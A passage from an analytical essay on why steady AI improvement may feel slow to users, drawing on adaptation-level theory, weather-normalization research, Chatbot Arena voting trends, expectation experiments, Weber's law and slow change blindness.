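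In the calculations so far, a gap of 10 points is twice as impressive as a gap of 5. Psychologists usually assume that the response to gains flattens out, and Baucells and Sarin use a square root in their numerical examples. With that curve, the average response over time is almost 50% higher for a release every 2 months than for one every 29 months (2.23 against 1.53, in arbitrary units). Infrequent releases create huge gaps on release day, but the response grows much more slowly than the gap.

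Some evidence suggests that people prefer their gains spread out. *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes* (Loewenstein and Prelec, 1993) cites a study in which people generally expected to be happier winning $25 and $50 in two lotteries at different times than winning both together. So the usual assumption about gains predicts more satisfaction from small, regular releases, which is the opposite of the complaint about GPT-5. The prediction could fail if many steps were too small for people to notice.

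### Why steady progress might lose its effect

A user could learn the trend as well as the current level. Suppose she expects quality $p$ this month and a gain of $b$ by next month, and corrects both expectations when quality $x$ turns out to be different:

$$p_{t+1} = p_t + b_t + a\,(x_t - p_t)$$

$$b_{t+1} = b_t + c\,(x_t - p_t)$$

Here $c$ is the speed at which she revises the expected gain. As long as the models are better than she expected, $b$ keeps rising, so the gap cannot settle at 5 points. It settles only when she expects exactly the progress that occurs, with $b = g$ and $x = p$, which leaves no surprise.

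Even slow learning has a large effect over a few years. With $a = 0.25$, $c = 0.01$, an initial gap of 5 points and no expected improvement at the start, the surprise falls to about 3.5 points after one year, 1.9 after two and 1.1 after three, although the models improve at the same rate throughout. If progress then slowed from 15 points a year to 12, a user who had fully learned the old trend would be disappointed, because the models would fall short of her expectations by as much as 0.8 points.

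But a person who has learned the trend could state the rate of progress correctly if asked, as the forecasters who called GPT-5 "on-trend" did. Users who have never thought about a trend are perhaps more likely to mistake a lack of surprise for a lack of progress, but they are also less likely to have formed an exact expectation.

A second possibility is that people become less sensitive to differences. Luhmann and Intelisano describe how the economists Shane Frederick and George Loewenstein distinguished this effect, called desensitization, from a shift in the reference point. After such a shift, a person still reacts strongly to differences but judges them from a higher starting point.

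Going back to an old model can help distinguish a higher reference point from desensitization. Users whose reference point has risen should find the old model worse than it used to seem and dislike using it again, while desensitized users should hardly mind. Peter Gostev said he had difficulty finding anything interesting for the June 2023 version of GPT-4 to do. That fits a higher reference point better, though it is one person's remark. Ratings of unchanged models over time, where they exist, are a better test.

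People can also be disappointed because they failed to foresee their own adaptation, a tendency called projection bias. Baucells and Sarin represent it by placing a person's predicted reference point between her present one and the one she will have. In March 2023, a GPT-4 user who imagined a model as good as GPT-5 might have pictured a jump of almost 24 points. If she then used the best model available at every stage, and adapted at the assumed speed, she would have experienced a jump of about 5. Even if she had foreseen half of her adaptation, she would have expected a jump of 14 or 15 points. Projection bias can therefore make an improvement disappointing, which adaptation alone does not do.

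### Satisfaction with improvement itself

Other research suggests that people enjoy improvement for as long as it lasts. In *Velocity Relation*, Hsee and Abelson (1991) proposed that satisfaction depends on how fast an outcome is changing, as well as on its level and its distance from a reference level. They tested the idea with hypothetical outcomes, first in questionnaires and then on a computer screen, and both tests supported it.

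In one of the experiments, described by Loewenstein and Prelec, people played a game in which their chance of winning rose or fell at one of three speeds. Players whose chance rose found the game more satisfying than those whose chance fell, and the difference was greater when the chance changed faster. If people respond to AI in the same way, an index that rises by 15 points a year should please them for as long as it keeps rising at that rate.

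This contradicts the idea that a learned trend stops being satisfying, but it agrees with the simple adaptation rule. If $\Delta x_t$ is the improvement in month $t$, the gap above a reference point that has been adapting for a long time is

$$d_t = \Delta x_t + (1-a)\,\Delta x_{t-1} + (1-a)^2\,\Delta x_{t-2} + \dots$$

The gap is thus a weighted sum of recent improvements, so a person who reacts to it will look much like one who reacts to the rate of change. Loewenstein and Prelec likewise argue that someone who adapts to the latest level will experience an improving sequence as continual gains.

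Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory also predicts lasting satisfaction. According to Luhmann and Intelisano, it holds that people judge something by how close it comes to the best they have known and by how many of their past experiences it beats. A model that is even slightly better than every earlier one should rate highly on both counts.

People's preference for improvement depends on whether they see events as a series. Loewenstein and Prelec asked 48 museum visitors to schedule one weekend with an irritating aunt and another with friends. When the weekends were consecutive, 90% put the aunt first so that the better weekend came last. When they were six months apart, only 52% did. By this reasoning, releases two months apart should be easier to enjoy as a series than releases 29 months apart. But the visitors were planning imaginary weekends, and people may plan for improvement without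 enjoying it much when it comes.

*The Relative Weighting of Position and Velocity in Satisfaction*, a questionnaire study, found that the rate of change carried more weight when the question presented the outcome as a change, when people valued the outcome for its own sake, and when they had control over it. Someone who uses a chatbot for work values it as a means to something else and has no control over when it improves, so how good it is may matter more to her than how fast it improves. *Moving Beyond Discrepancies* (2009) found further support for an effect of the rate of change in two studies, but these concerned people pursuing goals, who usually have more influence over their progress than a chatbot user has over the next release.

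Hsee and Abelson's results are therefore a good reason to doubt that steady progress must become dull. They are weaker evidence that it stays satisfying for years, because a questionnaire about hypothetical outcomes cannot measure how someone will feel after two years of regular upgrades.

### A moving baseline in the weather

The best field measurement of a moving baseline comes from a study of how people react to the weather. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) analysed 2.18 billion tweets that 12.8 million people posted in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted the tweets containing words about the weather, on the principle that people comment more on weather they find unusual.

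To find out what people were comparing the weather with, the researchers calculated each county's average temperature from 1981 to 1990 for each week of the year. Some places and seasons had since warmed and others had cooled, so the researchers could compare how much people commented on similar temperatures in places with different recent histories. They used 15 years of past temperatures for each county and controlled for rain, cloud, humidity and the number of Twitter users.

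Unusual temperatures soon stopped attracting comment. In the coldest quarter of the data, a week 3°C below the 1980s average at first produced extra tweets about the weather. In counties that had been that cold for more than five years in a row, it no longer did. Moore and colleagues estimated the baseline for a given week in year $y$ as

$$B_y = \sum_{k=2}^{8} w_k\,T_{y-k}$$

where $T_{y-k}$ is the temperature in the same week $k$ years earlier. The weights $w_k$ add up to one and depend on how strongly each past year reduced the reaction to the present. Weather from two to four years earlier counted most.

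Under steady change, this baseline behaves like the reference point in the simple rule, trailing the current temperature by the yearly change multiplied by the average age of the memories in it. Moore and colleagues combined it with 40 climate simulations of a high-emissions future. The warming by 2100 was very large relative to the 1981–2010 average, but it remained only slightly above zero relative to the moving baseline. In 26% of years, the weather would have seemed colder than expected.

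The last figure shows that ordinary variation from year to year can hide a small, constant gap, an effect that the simple rule leaves out. The quality of a chatbot's answers also varies from one question to the next, so a user might have trouble noticing a real gap of a few index points, even if her reference point trailed the current models exactly according to the rule.

The researchers then asked why people had stopped commenting. Either the weather no longer bothered them, perhaps because they had learned to cope with it, or it bothered them just as much but no longer surprised them. To find out which, the researchers measured the mood of tweets that did not mention the weather. Unusual cold and unusual humid heat both made these tweets more negative, and this effect persisted after five to ten years of exposure, long after the comments had faded.

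Moore and colleagues call this normalization without adaptation. By adaptation they mean a reduction in the harm itself, so a shift in the reference point alone does not count. They found no sign that the harm faded over the 15 years they examined, which does not prove that it never fades.

The same distinction applies to benefits. A programmer may stop mentioning that a language model writes her test code while it still saves her an hour a day, so counting enthusiastic posts would poorly estimate how much the model helped her. This is an argument by analogy, because the study measured discomfort, and pleasant effects might not last as long.

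The study has other limits. News organizations wrote less than 5% of a sample of the tweets, but news coverage may have influenced what everyone else considered worth mentioning. The results also apply only to average temperatures. Moore and colleagues suggest that storms, floods and wildfires may be harder to get used to. The same might be true of a dramatic new AI ability.

The window of two to eight years cannot be applied to AI. A person experiences the last week of March once a year, so a baseline of several years contains only a handful of comparable weeks. Someone can use a chatbot more times than that in one morning. The researchers also measured past exposure in whole years, so they could not have detected a baseline that shifted within a few months. The speed varied even for weather, as comments on hot, humid weather faded faster than comments on cold, though the estimates were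 less precise. To be cautious, the researchers used the slower cold-weather baseline for their projections.

If the window for weather also applied to AI, people in August 2025 would have compared GPT-5 with what they had used between 2017 and 2023, and for most of that time ChatGPT did not exist. Their comparisons would have been with experiences at least two years old, so progress of 15 points a year would have produced a gap of at least 30 points. GPT-5 would then have astonished almost everyone, but it did not. If a moving baseline explains that reaction, the baseline must move much faster for AI than for the weather, and only data on people using AI can show whether it does.

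## Evidence that people judge unchanged AI models more harshly over time

Users regularly complain that an AI model has got worse since its release. One person on OpenAI's forum, in a thread called *Perceived Drop in GPT-5 Quality Over the Last Few Weeks*, admitted having no technical evidence but wrote that GPT-5 "does not feel like the same model from launch". Another, in *GPT-5.4 in Codex Feels Degraded*, said that using the model in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, felt like talking to GPT-3.5. A third, in *Need to have serious discussion with the $200/month plan*, described a recurring "honeymoon phase" after each release, followed by a slow decline.

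People may complain that a model has gotten worse because the model has changed or because they judge it differently. When people first made this complaint about GPT-4, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) thought it more likely that they were noticing more of its flaws now that the novelty had worn off. Much the same thing would happen if people's standards rose. Since a worse model and a stricter judge lead to the same complaints, the complaints alone are not enough to determine which is responsible.

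### Cases in which the product did change

Some of the complaints were justified. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In one test, they gave each version 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, and asked whether each was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, barely better than guessing, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. They had prompted the models to reason step by step. The March version of GPT-4 did so, in answers averaging 638 characters, but the June version's answers averaged four characters and called almost every number composite.

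Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, replied that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but its capability had not. They argued that capabilities come from pre-training, and that later fine-tuning brings them out or suppresses them. The early version of the paper they were responding to had tested only prime numbers. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version guessed "prime" almost every time and the June version guessed "composite".

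Chen, Zaharia and Zou included composites in a later version of their paper and still found a large drop. The two results are compatible, because Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30. More than half of the composites in the range are even, and the March model could recognize those. The distinction between behaviour and capability matters little to a user, since a prompt that worked in March could fail in June.

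GPT-4 did improve at questions that require combining several facts, and Zou told Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general. *ChatLog* (2023) tested ChatGPT on the same benchmark questions every month and every day, and most of the shifts it found were below 5%, according to Chen, Zaharia and Zou.

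A product can also get worse while the model inside it stays the same. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints about Claude Code, its programming tool, to three changes. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool respond faster. On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April it instructed the models to write less, which lowered performance by 3% in one of its later tests. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the model weights were not affected. Willison (2026), who had been sceptical of the complaints about GPT-4, accepted that those about Claude Code were "grounded in real problems".

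Anthropic had similar problems the year before. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs, one of which sent requests to the wrong kind of server. In the worst hour, this bug affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, and about 30% of Claude Code users during the period had at least one message misrouted. In both years, the company at first found users' reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and its tests did not detect the problems. A developer's failure to find a fault is therefore weak evidence that users are imagining it.

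OpenAI's investigation of Codex had a less clear result. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) reported that the Codex team had found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline. The team blamed a combination of smaller faults and shifts in behaviour over time. All of these are companies' accounts of their own products, and outsiders cannot easily check them.

### Blind votes on fixed models

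Researchers need people to rate the same unchanged model repeatedly over a long period, without knowing which model it is, to find out whether the judges change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found such ratings in the votes on Chatbot Arena (later called LMArena) and reported on them in a November preprint, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. Visitors to the site compare answers from two unnamed models and vote that one is better, that they are tied or that both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

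The researchers used the site's public log from May 2023 to 14 August 2024 and kept only votes on pairs of models whose versions were fixed. The fixed models included 33 dated versions that developers publish as unchanging, such as the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and 73 models with published weights. The researchers excluded 23 model names that could refer to a changing model. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs.

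They describe each vote with a simple model. The voter perceives the two answers as having quality $q_a$ and $q_b$, and has an acceptance threshold $r$, which is the quality an answer must reach to be good enough. The voter rejects both answers when

$$\max(q_a, q_b) < r$$

and otherwise prefers the better one. The threshold $r$ is thus a kind of reference point. For the same two models, the share of "both are bad" votes can rise because $r$ rises, or because voters look more closely and notice more flaws, which lowers $q_a$ and $q_b$. Chen, Zheng and Zhu call voters pickier in either case, and the votes cannot distinguish between the two. The share can also rise for reasons that have nothing to do with voters' standards, such as harder prompts, a change in how a company runs the model or a redesign of the website.

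To measure the trend, the researchers fitted the equation

$$y = \alpha_p + \beta\,t + \text{error}$$

where $y$ is 1 for a "both are bad" vote and 0 for any other, and $t$ is the number of months since May 2023. Each pair $p$ has its own constant $\alpha_p$, which absorbs how good its two models are. The slope $\beta$ therefore depends only on how votes on the same pair change over time.

### More rejections but a steady ranking

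Voters became harsher over time, with the share of "both are bad" votes on a given pair of models rising by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share averaged 17.1% over the whole period. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. The share rose for all fourteen, and for the group as a whole it went from 15.5% to 23.3%. The later votes came on average 5.3 months after the earlier ones, so the rise was about 1.5 points a month.

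A modest change in standards could explain the whole increase from 15.5% to 23.3%. If the quality of the better answer is normally distributed across votes, the threshold would have to rise by only a little under 0.3 standard deviations.

The additional "both are bad" votes replaced votes for one of the two answers, while the share of ties stayed the same. When voters chose a winner between models of clearly different strength, they picked the stronger model about two-thirds of the time. That fraction showed no trend over seven and a half months in 2024, although the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points.

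Voters can decide which of two answers is better by looking only at the answers on the screen, but to decide whether either is good enough they must rely on a remembered standard. That standard can become stricter or more lenient over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu cite a study of an online labour market in which average ratings rose sharply without a matching rise in the quality of the work.

The steady ranking is also evidence against desensitization. If voters had become less sensitive to differences between models, they should have picked the stronger model less often and declared more ties, but neither happened in 2024. The evidence from 2023 is less clear. The stronger model's share of wins fell as far as 9.4 points below its May 2023 level, then settled at about 5 points below it. Voters cast few votes in those months, and those votes covered a small set of early models.

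### The same voters and newcomers

Ratings of an unchanged product often fall because enthusiasts buy it first and less enthusiastic customers follow. Chen, Zheng and Zhu therefore checked whether individual voters had become harsher, and separately examined each voter's first recorded vote. The table gives the monthly rise in "both are bad" votes for these and several other subsets.

| Votes included | Rise per month (points) | Standard error |
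|---|---|---|
| All votes on fixed pairs | 1.71 | 0.18 |
| January to August 2024 only | 1.91 | 0.23 |
| Last week of the log left out | 1.56 | 0.17 |
| Pairs judged over at least six months | 1.10 | 0.16 |
| Easy, single-turn requests in English | 1.30 | 0.17 |
| Models whose answers stayed the same length | 1.16 | 0.16 |
| Same voter, seen over at least a month | 1.90 | 0.13 |
| Same voter on the same pair | 2.30 | 0.68 |
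| First recorded votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 | 0.13 |

Individual voters became harsher, which a change in who was voting cannot explain. Newcomers also arrived with higher standards. For the same pair of models, a voter's first recorded vote was 11.6 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad" in August 2024 than in May 2023. These voters had no earlier votes on the site, so they probably formed their standards elsewhere.

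Among people voting in the same month, those who had already voted on the site at least ten times were 2.6 points more likely than less experienced voters to reject both answers. But seeing a strong model's answer once did not make a voter's next verdict harsher. These results fit adaptation-level theory, in which people judge against a standard formed from many past experiences, better than they fit a simple contrast with the last answer seen.

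### Better models, similar share of rejections

While voters were becoming harsher, the models on the site were getting much better. Chatbot Arena rates models on the Elo scale, which also ranks chess players. On this scale, a model rated $\Delta$ points above another has an expected score of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

with a tie counting as half a win. The average model rated 823 in May 2023 and 1,067 in August 2024. Its rating went from 177 points below the June 2023 version of GPT-4 to 67 points above it. Chen, Zheng and Zhu calculate that a model drawn from the August 2024 votes would score about 78% against one drawn from May 2023.

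The share of "both are bad" votes across the whole site was 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. For any fixed pair of models, the share rose by 17.8 points over the same period. Improvements in the models therefore offset almost all of the effect of harsher judging. If standards had stayed the same, voters should have rejected far fewer answers. Chen, Zheng and Zhu compare the result to a treadmill, as Brickman and Campbell did when describing happiness.

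The match between the first month and the last is partly luck. The site-wide share was as low as 13.8% in one of the months between, so the models were ahead of people's standards for part of the period. August 2024 had the highest share of any month, but its data cover only two weeks. On 7 August, daily votes rose from about 5,800 to 7,500, and the share of "both are bad" votes on fixed pairs rose by 8.7 points. A sudden change in who was voting or what they were asking seems a more likely cause than gradually rising standards. Leaving out that week hardly changes the monthly trend, but it would make the first and last months match less closely.

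### Removing the drift with frozen models

Eighteen unchanged models had at least 10,000 votes over four months or more. "Both are bad" votes rose significantly for 17 of them, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. Anyone who tracked these models one at a time would have concluded that nearly all of them had got worse.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu then tried to remove the drift. For each model, they estimated how much harsher voters were in each calendar month, using only pairs that did not include that model. They subtracted these estimates from the votes on the model's own pairs. For example, if votes on other models were 5 points harsher in June than in January, a 5-point rise for the model would disappear. The average trend fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Three models kept a significant rise and one had a significant fall.

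This method is called re-anchoring, and it could help a developer investigate complaints. Suppose rejections of a product rise by 6 points while rejections of several frozen models, judged by the same people in the same months, rise by 5. The product itself then accounts for about one point of the increase. The comparison would require similar prompts for the product and the frozen models. Judging a set of saved answers would be a stricter check because the task would also stay the same.

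Developers also train models on people's judgments of which answers are acceptable. If they combine judgments from 2023 and 2024, an answer of the same quality may count as acceptable in one year and unacceptable in the next. Correcting for this isn't always desirable, because if people's needs have really grown, the newer judgments reflect what they want from AI now. Chen, Zheng and Zhu suggest reporting both the raw and the corrected figures.

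Re-anchoring removes any drift the models share, whatever its cause. Harder prompts or a redesigned website would affect all the models at once, just as rising standards would, and the month effects would absorb any of these changes. The fall from 1.40 to 0.19 therefore shows that the models did not deteriorate separately, but the shared drift could have a cause other than a change in the voters.

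### Other explanations for the harsher votes

The most serious alternative explanation is that prompts got harder. As people learn what AI can do, they may ask for more, and both answers may then fail more often even though nobody's standards have risen. The log contains no prompts, only labels for features such as language, complexity and whether the request involved code or mathematics. A language model assigned the difficulty labels, using the same written criteria for both years. Accounting for prompt and conversation features lowers the trend only from 1.71 to 1.57.

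The researchers also estimated that, for unrecorded features of the prompts to explain the whole trend, prompts would have to account for 23% of the variation in votes, assuming these features mattered as much as the recorded ones. The recorded features account for only 2%, which makes this explanation unlikely but doesn't rule it out. The closest to a direct test comes from prompts that recurred frequently, for which the estimate is 1.61 points a month, with a margin of error that includes zero.

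A fixed model can also behave differently if a company changes its settings, as the Claude Code case showed. Chen, Zheng and Zhu looked for signs of this in the length of models' answers, which was stable for only 8 of the 40 models they checked. Among those 8, the trend was 1.16 points a month, about a third lower than the 1.71 for all models. Pairs that voters judged over at least six months give a similar figure, 1.10. These pairs are few and mostly involve older open models, but they show the change over time most directly. The typical vote in the full analysis came from a pair that was on the site for only about two months, so the 15-month trend is pieced together from many short ones. A rise of a little over one point a month is therefore a more cautious estimate than 1.71.

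The evidence about individual voters has another weakness because the log identifies them by network address. Several people in an office or university can share an address, and one person can vote from several. When a voter seems to become harsher, the later votes could therefore sometimes be from a different person at the same address. This problem affects newcomers' first votes less, but people who first tried the site in 2024 may have differed from those who first tried it in 2023.

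Even if voters did become pickier, exposure to better AI may not be the reason. The log doesn't record what other AI they had used, and the average quality of models on the site rose almost in a straight line, so anything else that grew steadily over those months, such as general scepticism about AI, would match the votes equally well. Rejections also didn't rise consistently when a new top model arrived. They fell by 1.3 points when a new version of GPT-4 Turbo appeared in April 2024, then jumped by 5 when GPT-4o appeared that May. Chen, Zheng and Zhu propose a direct test of the cause, in which people use stronger or weaker AI and then rate the same saved answers.

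If better models caused the harsher judgments, people's standards for AI must adjust faster than their idea of normal weather. A baseline at least two years old, like the one for weather, could hardly have risen in response to models released during the same 15 months. But we can't tell from the votes how much faster standards for AI adjust, because under steady progress, standards that adjust slowly eventually rise at the same rate as those that adjust quickly.

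The log also ends a month before the first reasoning models were released and a year before GPT-5. On Epoch AI's index, the best score rose by less than 4 points during the voting period and by 20 in the following twelve months. Nobody has published a comparable analysis of whether standards also rose faster over that year.

### Harsher verdicts and beliefs about progress

People can reject an old model more often without believing that progress has stalled. If a voter accepted GPT-4's answers in 2023 but rejected them in 2024 because she had seen better ones, she had noticed the improvement. Chatbot Arena never asked its visitors how fast they thought AI was improving, so its votes don't show whether they thought progress had slowed.

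The votes are better evidence about why people say a particular model "got dumber" than about why they feel progress has stagnated, which the votes could explain only indirectly, through the treadmill. Someone who judges progress by how often AI disappoints her would have found little overall change between May 2023 and August 2024, even though the models had improved a great deal. If she compared an old answer with a new one, she would probably still prefer the new one.

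### Descriptions and first impressions

People's standards depend on more than experience. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, tested the effect of what people hear about a model before they use it. Each of the 162 participants used one of six models, three from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, after reading a page about a model from the same company. The page described the model they were about to use, a better one or a worse one. Some people using GPT-3.5, for instance, read that they had GPT-5.

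Before using the model, people who had read an overly flattering description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for those who had read an unflattering one. Participants then used the model to recreate a picture, write to an employer about a sales job and invent funny acronyms. Afterwards, ratings had fallen in the first group and risen in the second, but the gap had not fully closed. Ratings fell slightly even among people who had read an accurate description.

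The description had no detectable effect on the quality of the work, which depended on how capable the model really was. Participants' opinions changed according to whether the model had met their expectations and how confident they had become in using it, but the quality of their work did not predict the change. However, GPT-5 graded the work, and its scores correlated with human raters' scores at only about 0.3, roughly the same as the human raters' agreement with one another. With scores this noisy, the study could easily have missed a real link between quality and opinion.

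The experiment helps explain the reaction to GPT-5 after OpenAI's promises. People who expected too much of a model lowered their opinion of it after using it, as GPT-5's critics did. Yet they still rated it higher than people who had expected too little. Hype can therefore make a release disappointing without giving it a worse reputation than a modest description would have. However, the participants read one page and used the model for a single session, whereas the public had waited more than two years for GPT-5.

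Morabito and colleagues argue that votes on Chatbot Arena partly measure expectations too. Because the site hides the models' names, a description of one model can affect its votes only if people recognize its style. But publicity about AI in general could have raised the acceptance threshold for every model. Some of the rise between 2023 and 2024 may therefore come from what people had heard AI could do rather than from using better models themselves.

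## Why many small improvements are noticed less than one large one

Rising standards explain why people judge an old model more harshly, but not why frequent releases should make progress feel slower. Under the simple adaptation rule, models are on average equally far above a user's reference point whether they come out every 2 months or every 29. But the rule assumes that people notice every gap, however small. If they miss gaps below a certain size, the way developers divide an improvement among releases strongly affects how much of it people notice.

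### Weber's law and the just noticeable difference

The just noticeable difference is the smallest change that an observer reliably detects. In the nineteenth century Ernst Weber asked people to compare lifted weights and found that this difference grows in proportion to the weight. Penconek (2025), in *Weber's Law as the emergent phenomenon of choices based on global inhibition*, writes the law as

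$$\Delta I = k\,I$$

where $I$ is the intensity of the first stimulus, $\Delta I$ is the just noticeable difference and $k$ is a constant called the Weber fraction. If $k$ were 5%, someone holding one kilogram would notice an extra 50 grams, but someone holding ten would need an extra 500.

The law holds roughly for sight, hearing, pressure, smell and taste, but it fails at the extremes. In very dim light, people need a larger percentage change to notice a difference. Penconek also gives a formula that other researchers fitted to people's judgments of pure tones, in which the Weber fraction falls from about 43% for the quietest tones to 12% for the loudest. This is a fairly mild departure from the law, since the loudest tones were about 30 million times as intense as the quietest.

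The threshold for noticing a difference "reliably" is set by convention. The chance of noticing rises smoothly from 0 to 100% as the difference grows, and according to *A review of human sensory dynamics*, the usual methods place the threshold between 65% and 80%.

Weber's law applies only to scales with a true zero, such as METR's time horizon. The Epoch Capabilities Index has no true zero, so an improvement on a score of 150 can't meaningfully be described as 5%. If the time horizon doubles every 6.2 months, a model released seven weeks after another has a horizon about 20% longer, and one released 29 months later has a horizon about 25 times as long. Users who needed a 50% increase to notice anything would miss every seven-week step but could hardly miss the 29-month one. Steady doubling produces the same percentage increase over any two equal intervals, so the law doesn't imply that it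 gets harder to notice as models improve. The steps become less noticeable only if releases get closer together.

We can use a just noticeable difference to judge whether people will notice a step between models, but not how impressive they will find a large one. Adding up the just noticeable differences between GPT-4 and GPT-5 therefore would not show how large the whole gain should feel. Gustav Fechner took this approach to the senses in 1860, assuming that each just noticeable difference adds the same amount to a sensation, which makes loudness a logarithmic function of intensity. *A Unified Theory of Psychophysical Laws in Auditory Intensity Perception* reports that Stevens's power law replaced Fechner's formula, and that researchers could not predict the loudness of two different sounds from their just noticeable differences.

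### Ten steps of 40 Elo points

On Chatbot Arena's Elo scale, a model rated 400 points above its predecessor should win about 91% of comparisons. If the developer releases the same improvement in ten steps of 40 points, each new model should beat the one before it only about 56% of the time, which to a single user is only slightly better than chance. Each step multiplies the odds of winning by 1.26, so ten steps multiply them by 10, and the final model should still beat the original about 91% of the time.

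A user who compares two models blind on her own prompts might want at least an 80% chance of recognizing the better model, and at most a 5% chance of seeing a difference between two equally good ones. She needs eight comparisons to detect a gap of 400 points, calling the new model better if it wins at least seven, but about 470 comparisons to detect a gap of 40 points. The next model would probably be released before she finished those 470.

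People pick the better of two models 65–80% of the time when the gap between them is about 110 to 240 Elo points. If that gap is the just noticeable difference, a step of 40 points is well below it, and a step of 400 is well above it.

These figures describe the average voter, who sees both answers side by side. Votes are inconsistent partly because tastes differ and partly because both models handle some prompts equally well. Someone who works on one kind of difficult problem may therefore see a clear difference between models that voters can barely tell apart. But people who switch to a new model usually compare its answers with what they remember of the old one, which is harder than comparing two answers on a screen.

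A model can improve only slightly on a capability index and still gain a lot in users' votes. In Interconnects, Nathan Lambert writes that Gemini 2.5 Pro made the biggest jump in Elo since GPT-4 Turbo passed the first Claude. On Epoch AI's index, it was only 2 points ahead of the previous leader.

### A noticing threshold for the two release schedules

In the adaptation example, models improved by 15 index points a year, and each month the user's reference point moved a quarter of the way toward the current model's score. Suppose she notices only gaps of more than 10 points between the two.

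With a release every 29 months, the gap starts at 36.3 points and shrinks to 27.2, 20.4, 15.3, 11.5 and then 8.6, so she notices the improvement for five of the 29 months. With a release every two months, the gap alternates between 5.7 and 4.3 points, so she never notices any improvement.

Nobody has measured such a threshold for AI, and the result is sensitive to both assumptions.

| Fraction closed each month | Noticing threshold | Noticed, release every 29 months | Noticed, release every 2 months |
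|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10 points | 5 months in 29 | never |
| 0.25 | 5 points | 7 months in 29 | every other month |
| 0.25 | 4 points | 8 months in 29 | always |
| 0.50 | 10 points | 2 months in 29 | never |
| 0.10 | 10 points | 13 months in 29 | always |

If the threshold is lower or the reference point adapts more slowly, frequent releases are noticed more than one large release, because the model always stays ahead of the reference point. With a threshold of 10 points, frequent releases go unnoticed only if the reference point closes more than about 13% of the gap each month.

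A sharp threshold is also a simplification. If the chance of noticing a gap rose gradually around 10 points, with a standard deviation of 4, the user would notice a gap of 5.7 points about one time in seven. Frequent releases would then seem to bring only occasional, slight improvements.

If the threshold for noticing an improvement is 10 points, someone who always used the top model on the index would have noticed no improvement when GPT-5 came out, while someone who had used only GPT-4o would have been impressed. The first person would not have noticed even o1, which was about 9 points above her reference point.

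This explanation requires the user's reference point to rise even when she doesn't notice an improvement. If it stayed fixed until she noticed one, the small gains would add up until they crossed the threshold, and she would then notice them all at once. The votes on Chatbot Arena suggest that standards do rise, but they don't show whether standards rise without people noticing that the models are better.

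### Slow changes that viewers miss

Experiments on vision show that people can overlook changes far larger than the just noticeable difference if the changes happen gradually. The first such study, *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption* (Simons, Franconeri and Reimer, 2000), used pairs of photographs that differed in one object, which was either missing from one photograph or a different colour. When one photograph instantly replaced the other, nine viewers spotted 97% of the objects that appeared or disappeared and 92% of the colour changes. When the first photograph dissolved into the second over 12 seconds, other viewers found only 64% of the objects and 31% of the colour changes, although they knew that something was changing and were searching for it. Some of those successes were probably luck, because people who saw only one photograph and guessed what would change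 were right 16–20% of the time.

Larger changes were no easier to find than smaller ones. Simons and colleagues think viewers missed changes because their attention was elsewhere, since they could see a change happening if they were already looking at the right place. Unlike a sudden change, a slow one does not attract attention.

The researchers also showed some people the first photograph for about 11 seconds, then a blank screen for a quarter of a second, then the second photograph. These viewers found 41% of the colour changes, more than the people who had watched continuously. Perhaps they tried harder to memorize the first photograph because they knew they would need to remember it. One participant in a pilot study did something similar by studying the picture at the start, closing her eyes until the film had finished and then looking for differences. A chatbot user who skips several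 models also sees the change all at once, but she seldom memorizes the old model's answers first.

Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024), in *A novel, semi-automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli*, found an even larger effect with cartoons in which a big object near the centre slowly changed colour. In three of them, an area faded from yellow to orange over 16 seconds, and none of 50 viewers reported it. When the same change took one second, nearly 80% of another 32 viewers reported it. These videos were the most effective of the set, and across all colours and pictures, viewers reported 12% of the slow changes.

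Practice did not help people notice slow changes. In two further experiments, 132 people each watched five videos and described any changes after each one. Only four ever reported a slow change, and none reported more than one. The videos also contained quick changes, which might have distracted the viewers, so Frey and colleagues removed these in a last experiment. Viewers still missed about 98% of the slow changes.

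Memory may not help much either. In *Memory representations during slow change blindness* (2024), most of the same researchers covered the coloured area at the end of a video and then asked viewers whether a comparison colour matched the one that had just been there. They concluded that viewers had a precise but fragile memory of the latest moments and a longer-lasting memory that was too coarse to distinguish the stages of the change. Even a viewer who deliberately compared the beginning with the end might therefore miss the difference.

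A slow change can also alter how the present looks. Frey and Whitney (2026), in *Slow change blindness from serial dependence*, showed people a cartoon couch whose colour drifted for up to 40 seconds, then asked them to pick its current colour from a wheel. Of 198 people, 78% said they had noticed no change. Their choices were biased towards earlier colours, and the bias grew as the colour drifted further from the original. After the full 40 seconds, people typically picked the colour the couch had been about 27 seconds earlier.

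In another version, the couch suddenly turned into a boat of the same colour just as the question appeared. The bias was much smaller, and 53% of 185 people said they had noticed a change. Frey and Whitney concede that some of them may have meant the change from couch to boat. A new product name might prompt users to take a fresh look at a model. That would support the view that OpenAI should have called o1 GPT-5, but this experiment is weak evidence for it.

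### What the experiments can say about AI

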